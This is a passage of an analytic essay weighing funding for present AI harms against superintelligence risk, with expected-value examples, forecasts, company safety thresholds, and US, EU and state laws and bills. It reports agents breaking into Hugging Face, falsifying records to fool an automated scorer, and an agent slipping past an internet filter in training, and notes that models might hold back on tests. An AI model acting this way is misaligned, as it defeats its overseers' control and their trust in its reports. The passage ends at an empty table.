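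Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He calls even that rate a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. He concludes that anyone who wants to set the danger aside, expert or not, needs an exceptionally strong case.

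*Nature* did not have such a case, so Price's criticism of the editorial is fair. But his rule only helps people decide which risks to take seriously. A doctor who takes every chest pain seriously still has to decide whom to treat first, which depends partly on how much the treatment would help. Price doesn't claim otherwise, and he recommends working on both kinds of risk.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the fullest case for putting present harms first. The four AI researchers were responding to a May 2023 public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accept that a superintelligence could in principle cause extinction, but they think this is very unlikely and expect people to have warning.

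Richards and colleagues argue, in part, that greater intelligence is not the usual cause of extinctions. Plants spreading across the land in the Late Devonian period probably changed the atmosphere enough to help wipe out three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. A species eliminates another by competing for the same resources, hunting it or ruining its environment. AI does none of these things at present, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials. An AI system that killed its suppliers would soon stop working, unless mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories could all run without people. Richards and colleagues regard every large step towards an economy that can run without people as a checkpoint at which people could intervene, along with any government decision to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

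The checkpoints are a good reason to doubt that extinction is close, but a weaker reason to postpone research, because people have to notice a checkpoint and know what to do when they reach it. OpenAI's staff saw an agent using a message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the tests continue. Yampolskiy also observes that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence. People could also permanently lose power to AI systems that still needed people to run the mines.

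Richards and colleagues do not want research on extinction to stop. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws and academics can study only so many problems, so making ASI a top priority would take effort away from work on surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs. They add that work on these present harms would not get in the way of preventing extinction and might well help. Their conclusion depends on this carry-over as much as on the low probability they give extinction.

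### A calculation with two kinds of work

Suppose a funder has a fixed sum and can spend it on present systems or on problems specific to superhuman ones. The expected benefits are

Present work: p₁·L₁·d₁ + c·p₂·L₂·d₂

ASI work: p₂·L₂·d₂

Here p₁ is the probability of a disaster from present systems, L₁ is the loss it would cause, and d₁ is the fraction of that risk the money would remove. The terms with subscript 2 are the same quantities for superhuman systems. Carry-over, c, is 0 if work on present systems does nothing about the superhuman risk, and 1 if it reduces that risk as much as the same money spent on ASI work.

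Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster from present systems has a 50 percent chance of happening and would kill 10,000 people, and that spending the money on present work would remove 1 percent of the risk. That would prevent 0.5 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 50 deaths on average, before any carry-over. Suppose also that a disaster from superhuman systems has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people, and that spending the money on ASI work would remove only 0.001 percent of the risk. That would prevent 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 800 deaths on average.

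Carry-over narrows the gap, because present work then earns a share of the 800 as well.

| Carry-over (c) | Deaths prevented by present work | Deaths prevented by ASI work | Value of p₂ above which ASI work wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 800 | 0.0625% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 800 | 0.125% |
| 0.9 | 770 | 800 | 0.625% |
| 0.95 | 810 | 800 | 1.25% |

With these numbers, ASI work ranks first unless carry-over (c) exceeds about 0.94. If the probability of a superhuman disaster (p₂) is below 0.0625 percent, present work ranks first even with no carry-over. Price argues that the loss from such a disaster (L₂) is so large that even a small probability matters. Richards and colleagues think that p₂ is tiny and c is high, and either belief could be enough to put present work first.

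The formula doesn't include the label "artificial superintelligence", so the label can affect the ranking only by changing one of the estimates, usually by changing which disasters the funder counts. A funder who drops the label and counts every disaster in which people lose control of AI, including those caused by the weaker systems that Carlsmith describes, should use a higher probability, a smaller average loss and a higher carry-over. If these are 5 percent, 1 billion deaths and 0.9, each kind of work prevents 500 deaths and the funder has no reason to prefer either. Both calculations describe the same world and differ only in how they group the risks, so a funder should check that a ranking holds when the risks are grouped differently.

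The formula also omits the help that ASI work can give with present harms. Richards and colleagues give the example of detecting manipulative behaviour that nobody programmed. Including this benefit would favour ASI work. However, carry-over could exceed 1. It may be too early to do anything useful about superhuman systems directly, as Littman suggested with his comparison to airbags before cars. If so, studying present systems might be the better way to prepare, and present work would then do more about both present harms and superintelligence.

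### What the forecasters are forecasting

To estimate p₂, a funder needs the chance that superhuman systems arrive and the chance that they then cause a disaster. Most published forecasts of arrival are about something less than ASI, and the exact event varies between forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast whether more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100, not when it would actually exist. The median expert gave this agreement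 an 80 percent chance and, if it happened, a median date of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050. If agreement meant that superhuman systems would soon follow, and those systems had a 2.5 percent chance of killing everyone, p₂ would be 1 percent, as in the example. Both assumptions are open to dispute. A question about what a panel will believe is also easy to misread as a question about AI itself. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error involving an earlier question of this type, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

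The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. They also forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they treat as AGI and which still falls short of ASI. Both moved their medians for this about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo from December 2030 and Lifland from January 2035.

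In August the group published a simpler way to estimate when an Automated Coder might arrive, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It starts with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months remaining = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder at 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which means the spring of 2028. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was biased downwards. Starting from 1.2 delays the date by about a year. Increasing the doubling time to 10 months delays it by almost two years, so the result depends heavily on a growth rate that the group infers partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The group also assumes that progress goes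 as fast as is technically feasible, so a funder who expects regulation or voluntary pauses should use later dates.

These forecasts have been unstable. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, then back to the end of 2030. Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2031 in four years and then to 2035. Other experts' forecasts also vary widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Nearly all the forecasts were far more conservative than the warnings from heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

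The ranking depends less on which forecast a funder believes than one might expect. In the example, halving the chance of arrival from 40 to 20 percent halves the 800 deaths to 400, but ASI work still ranks higher unless carry-over exceeds 0.875. The arrival date matters more for when to spend the money. If systems that match top experts arrive around 2029, research that takes three years has to start now. If they arrive in 2050, a funder could reasonably save some of the money until researchers have better stand-ins for superhuman systems.

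The panel's forecasts of catastrophe are closer to the inputs required by the formula. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a disaster in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table uses 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people, as L₂ and keeps d₂ at 0.001 percent.

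| Catastrophe by | Probability, slow progress | Deaths prevented by ASI work | Probability, rapid progress | Deaths prevented by ASI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 6.4 | 1% | 80 |
| 2050 | 1% | 80 | 5% | 400 |
| 2100 | 2% | 160 | 10% | 800 |

Without carry-over, present work prevents 50 deaths, which is enough to rank first only in the first row under slow progress. A full comparison would raise the 50 for longer periods, because present systems would also do more harm over them. For the rest of the century, present work ranks first only if carry-over exceeds about 0.69 under slow progress or 0.94 under rapid progress.

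This is the best available evidence on how much the prospect of far more capable AI changes the estimates. That prospect raises the experts' probability of a catastrophe caused by AI about fivefold, whether by 2050 or by 2100. The median expert attributed about 30 percent of all global catastrophic risk to AI under slow progress and about 67 percent under rapid progress. Richards and colleagues worry that talk of extinction takes attention from pandemics and nuclear war, and this worry is much more persuasive if progress is slow. But the experts' question also covered misuse and any other disaster that AI directly causes, so only part of the probability comes from systems that nobody can control.

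### Probabilities and losses have to match

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, seems to show far higher risks. The experts rated 24 AI risks on one scale, from discrimination and fraud to dangerous capabilities. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 85 percent.

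The forecasting panel's figures imply a much lower probability. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these give about a 16 percent chance by 2031, even though the event can be far smaller than a catastrophe in the MIT survey. Some of the difference arises because the MIT survey reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and because its 24 risks overlap. Most of it probably comes from how that survey defines a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

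A funder who multiplied this survey's 10 percent by 8 billion deaths would therefore get a meaningless number. The survey is more useful as a ranking. The five risks it ranked most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. That list doesn't divide neatly into present harms and risks from superintelligence, because false information is already a problem and concentration of power could get much worse with or without ASI.

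Some people distrust all such numbers. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as evidence that experts overestimate the dangers in their own field and that forecasts become much less accurate beyond a few years. This is a sound reason to give wide ranges, but not to use zero, which is also a forecast. Experts can underestimate progress too. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of the software tasks, measured in human expert time, that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

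A risk still belongs in the calculation when its probability is uncertain. Suppose a funder is 90 percent sure that superhuman systems pose no danger, but thinks that if they do, they have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The overall probability that they kill everyone is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

### Tiny probabilities and unknown returns

Richards and colleagues compare the concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so the worst outcome takes priority however unlikely it is. They observe that people don't set priorities this way. Governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, for example, even though asteroids could also cause extinction.

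Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". That reply works against the wager as long as the loss is finite. The example counts only people alive today, and the ranking changes once p₂ falls below 0.0625 percent. The wager is harder to resist if L₂ also includes future generations. With 8 trillion future people, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1.6 million, and it keeps falling as more people are counted. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion for an event that has never happened, so the ranking would then depend on a number nobody knows. A funder can avoid this by leaving future people out of the calculation, or by refusing to act on probabilities too small to estimate. Critics often tie concern about AI extinction to longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should be a major priority. But because the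 example counts only people alive today, someone who rejects longtermism can still rank ASI work first.

The least supported number in the example is d₂. Its value of 0.001 percent is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate it without a superhuman system to test methods on. If the true value is ten times smaller, ASI work prevents 80 deaths and ranks lower once carry-over exceeds 0.375. If it is a hundred times smaller, ASI work prevents 8 deaths and always ranks lower. d₂ could even be negative if research produced a convincing but mistaken safety assessment that led a company to release a dangerous system.

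Uncertainty about d₂ matters more than disagreement about dates. Forecasters' probabilities of arrival by 2050 might differ by a factor of two or three, while reasonable estimates of d₂ could differ by a factor of a thousand. The MIT survey gives only a rough idea of how much practical measures might help. The experts thought cost-effective efforts would reduce the severity of harm, but even with those efforts, they gave five risks, including dangerous capabilities and weapons, more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. They were rating efforts by companies and governments everywhere, so their answers are of little use for estimating what one more grant would achieve.

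The ranking also depends on how much other people already spend. The value of d is the effect of the next sum of money, and the first few researchers on a neglected problem may find out more than the next few hundred on a crowded one. As money moves into ASI work, its d should fall, so a funder with a large budget should rarely give everything to the top-ranked problem. Suppose there is no carry-over and each doubling of a budget prevents a fixed number of deaths, 50 for present work and 800 for ASI work. Present work should then get one-seventeenth of the money, about 6 percent. AI companies also have commercial reasons to fix products that embarrass them today, so more of the neglected work concerns superhuman systems.

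### People whom AI harms now

Counting deaths misses most of the harms that the *Nature* editorial and its supporters emphasize. Few people die because a welfare office uses a biased program or someone publishes a fake sexual image of them. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) says that such harms look trivial beside human annihilation but are "hardly inconsequential".

The formula can include nonfatal harms if someone is willing to say how they compare with death. In the example, present work matches ASI work, even without any carry-over, once L₁ reaches 160,000 deaths. That is equivalent to 16 million people each suffering a harm one hundredth as bad as death. Neither number is absurd for technology that hundreds of millions of people use. Present harms are also much more certain, so a funder who raises L₁ to count them has reason to raise p₁ too.

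Some obligations don't fit into the calculation. After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false face match, the city owed him a remedy regardless of any estimate of future deaths. A company whose product injures its users has the same kind of obligation. These duties fall on whoever caused the harm or has the job of preventing it. A charitable foundation that had no part in the arrest is freer to spend its money where it expects to prevent the most suffering. A ranking of causes therefore suits foundations and research agencies better than police forces or AI companies, which have to deal with the harm they cause whatever else they fund.

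### Doing without a ranking

Several writers think it is a mistake to choose between present and future risks. Baum (2016) proposed measures that would reduce both. AI researchers could adopt the norm that AI should benefit society instead of pursuing capability for its own sake. They could study how to prevent harmful side effects, whether from a military drone that might kill civilians or a superintelligence that trades shares. Governments could hire people who understand the technology to write competent rules for both kinds of system. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

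In the formula's terms, these writers have found work with high carry-over. That is a good reason to do this work first, and government expertise in particular would be useful under almost any forecast. But this work doesn't help with problems where carry-over seems low, such as judging arguments that no person can follow, so someone still has to decide whether to fund work on those.

Price quotes another reason to consider both, from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They point out that technology can be path-dependent: today's decisions may heavily constrain later ones. A country that lets a few companies run its public services with AI might find it hard to regulate those companies once they have much stronger systems. Path dependence makes present decisions more important even to someone who cares only about superintelligence,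 and it may make some of them urgent, because the easiest time to act can pass long before the danger arrives.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects are felt, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Mass unemployment might come from AI much like today's and still take decades to develop. A pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone designed with a chatbot would be extreme but could happen soon. The label "ASI" mainly describes how advanced the AI is. Separating the four questions doesn't tell a funder what to choose, but it makes it easier to see what people disagree about and harder to dismiss a risk as "long-term" when the real doubt is about how likely it is.

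People can also cooperate without settling their disagreement. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) recommend what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears biased software could both vote for outside evaluation of AI models. This works well for laws, where one rule can serve many purposes, but less well for budgets, because the two would soon disagree about what the evaluators should test. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023) suggest assessing a risk separately from its politics, so that people don't argue about who benefits from a warning instead of whether it is right. Their advice applies to both camps. *Nature* may be right to suspect that talk of all-powerful machines suits technology companies, but that doesn't affect p₂.

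Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the calculation itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people will remain able to control AI and that it will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to cope with whatever happens, through measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against cyberattacks.

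Distrust of the estimates makes resilience attractive, but it doesn't automatically favour present work. In the example with a carry-over of 0.5, if the probability of a superhuman disaster is 1 percent, a funder who chose present work saves 350 fewer lives than one who chose ASI work. If the probability is zero, choosing ASI work saves 50 fewer. Someone who wants to avoid the larger mistake would therefore choose ASI work.

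Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument against restrictions, such as limits on who may build or release powerful models. These would concentrate AI in fewer hands, which could make society more fragile even if superintelligence never came. Richards and colleagues similarly warn that limits on releasing models openly could hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. An unnecessary restriction may therefore create a new danger, while an unnecessary research grant wastes money. For this reason, a government should demand much better evidence about superintelligence before restricting AI because of it than a funder needs before paying a few researchers to study it.

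## What triggers safety duties in company policies and laws

AI developers already have safety duties, and almost none of them depend on whether anyone has built a superintelligence. The usual triggers for these duties are a model's abilities, the computing power used to train it, the harm it might do, and incidents that have already happened. AGI was once a trigger in a famous contract, and companion bills now before the US Congress would make ASI a trigger too.

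### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers three dangerous abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it might be dangerous before it leaves the company.

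For cyberattacks, High includes a model that can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. Critical includes one that can find unknown flaws in many heavily defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September. It restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Seven months separated the two decisions, so a year-long safety project begun at the first would have ended five months after the second.

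The self-improvement threshold comes closest to Good's intelligence explosion. A model is rated Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. The High threshold is far lower. A model meets it if its effect is roughly that of giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in a piece titled *2027* that OpenAI gave a later version of Astra this High rating in November 2026. This is thin evidence, but if it is right, a safeguard meant for runaway improvement has begun to apply to a model without anyone having to call it superintelligent.

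Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible, but an outsider would struggle to tell how much more help the model would have had to provide to cross the threshold.

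Companies also decide what happens after a model crosses a threshold, and they can change those rules. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The same month, according to Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the model's High rating required. OpenAI answered that the wording of the requirement was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

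The US government also has a capability trigger. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber abilities and to decide at what point a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

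The decision has very few consequences. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls the developers "voluntold" and criticises the order for containing no concrete measures to make AI itself safer. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) explains that most of the order instead requires agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences and prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed with AI.

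Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model to pass or fail it, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the test is any good or whether the NSA treats all companies alike. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so it would miss a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking.

Capability triggers are attractive because they are based directly on what makes a system dangerous, but capabilities are hard to measure. A model's score on a hacking test could depend on the software harness as much as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score did, so a company could lower the score by using a worse harness. A model might hold back if it recognised the test. Developers also can't test a model until they have at least partly trained it.

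### Computing power

The European Union avoids some of these problems by basing its trigger on the amount of computation used in training. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once the developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can extend these duties to a model below the threshold based on factors such as its benchmark results or number of users. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

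A developer can work out whether it will cross the line before it starts. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what Nvidia's widely used H100 can manage in practice. Reaching the threshold then takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

which is about 29 days on 10,000 chips. Nobody has to agree on what intelligence is, and an inspector can check the answer against chip purchases and electricity bills.

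Computing power is only a rough indicator of a model's ability. If developers' methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, so an equally dangerous successor will fall below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will exceed it. Developers can also make a model more capable without much extra training, by letting it reason for longer or giving it better software. The Commission's power to designate other models is a sensible remedy, but it brings back the disputes about ability that the threshold was meant to avoid.

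### Harm and its legal floors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning, and has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers above that revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, which gives some legal force to promises such as OpenAI's thresholds. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both this law and its own policy.

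The law then uses harm to define what developers must watch for. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. California's law therefore covers loss of control without defining superintelligence.

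New York's RAISE Act originally set its harm threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, amendments changed the threshold to match California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows.

These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's. A poison that might kill 60 people would count as a catastrophic risk under California's law but would fall far short of severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A lower threshold makes companies consider more kinds of accident rather than focus on the worst.

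SB 53's threshold is based on harm, but the law can apply before anyone dies because its definition covers foreseeable risks. Someone therefore has to judge what is foreseeable, and the developer usually judges first. Although the definition gives a specific number of deaths, 50, no one can measure whether a model poses a "material" risk of causing them.

### Incidents and the pauses of 2026

SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious AI incident of the year, might not have qualified. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the agents injured nobody. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents did falsify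 records, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, during a test of hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this meets the definition.

It did trigger a voluntary pause. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. That summer Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

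A less serious event set off a wider pause in September. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's account, reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Asking a chatbot a question does no harm in itself, but the bypass showed that the barrier OpenAI had built after the summer could fail.

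Not all the pauses began with an incident. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, and it stopped internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. The capability threshold worked as intended, leading to a pause before the model's release and without any known disaster. None of the companies had to decide whether its model was a superintelligence, and no law required the pauses.

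Incidents are hard to dismiss as speculation, and they can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test for. But someone has to notice them, and Anthropic overlooked its own breaches for months. A duty to report incidents can also give a company a reason not to look for them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to a Politico report on the website of Lieu's office, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), companies would have to report incidents and build the means to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if the government considered a model too dangerous. That would work quickly in an emergency, but the order would depend on an official's opinion.

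### The AGI clause

The best-known trigger based on a label was in OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft. The contract excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI's board decide when OpenAI had built it. OpenAI's standard for AGI, "most economically valuable work", left much open to dispute, and the company stood to gain billions of dollars by announcing AGI early.

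The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. This test is easier to check, but it has little to do with intelligence, since a highly intelligent system would fail it if its owners gave the system away.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract to require an independent panel of experts to confirm any announcement of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI. Under a further revision in April 2026, the payments run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, so they no longer depend on whether AGI has been declared.

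The clause was about money, and the companies may have dropped it for commercial reasons, but it is still a discouraging precedent. Two rich companies with excellent lawyers spent seven years trying to settle on a definition of AGI that both could rely on, and eventually did without one. A regulator would face the same problem with a developer that had much more reason to dispute the definition.

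OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a safety promise that also depends on AGI. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests that the trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it doesn't say who would estimate that chance. OpenAI has not yet invoked the promise.

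### Two bills that define superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, defined ASI in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. As the website Congress Docket summarises it, the definition includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. But the bill's duties would apply to any system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, whether or not it met this definition, according to the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

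Developers of such systems would have to take part in a federal testing programme. LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. The programme would test for signs of ASI and draw up options for the most extreme cases, including nationalisation. The energy secretary could redefine the covered systems with Congress's approval, so the law need not stay tied to 10²⁶. The bill went to a committee in September 2025 and has not become law.

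This is a fairly safe way to use a vague word, because no prison sentence depends on how experts define "superhuman". Officials use the label to decide what to look for, and if they apply it too broadly, they waste some time on unnecessary tests.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is riskier in this respect because it would make the label part of the definition of a crime. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, are sponsoring the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced it, although nobody claims that those agents were superintelligent. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty.

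Sanders and Casar changed their definition of ASI within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, described ASI as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined ASI as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A machine that only equalled people at many tasks would meet the first definition, which is closer to AGI than to ASI. The second is stricter but still doesn't specify how large the margin must be, or whether the comparison is with average people or leading experts.

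Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity. This criterion describes the danger directly and avoids the argument about domains, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets it. US courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, lists writing a legally defensible definition of superintelligence among the obstacles the bill's supporters still face.

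Perhaps for this reason, the bill has two other triggers that don't depend on the label. According to Landes, it would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up a safety review. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

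Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that the precursor ban would outlaw models already in use. The bill lists six characteristics, and a system would need only one of them to be banned. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors say in their press release that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list.

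The objection is strong. The sponsors could reply that automating the research process means doing all of it without people, which no company claims its models can do. But a prosecutor could read the phrase more broadly, and the list of precursors also includes deceiving humans, which ordinary chatbots can do. Casar has said that the bill would not pause every AI system. That is true of the computing threshold, but much harder to reconcile with the list.

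The companion bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported them, but the bills had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in that month's midterm elections, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto them.

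### GPT-6 Astra under each trigger

GPT-6 Astra shows how differently these triggers apply to the same model. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train Astra. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so Astra has almost certainly passed 10²⁵. It has probably passed 10²⁶ too, but that is less certain because developers have become more efficient. The table treats the bills as if they were already law.

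| Trigger | Status in November 2026 | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
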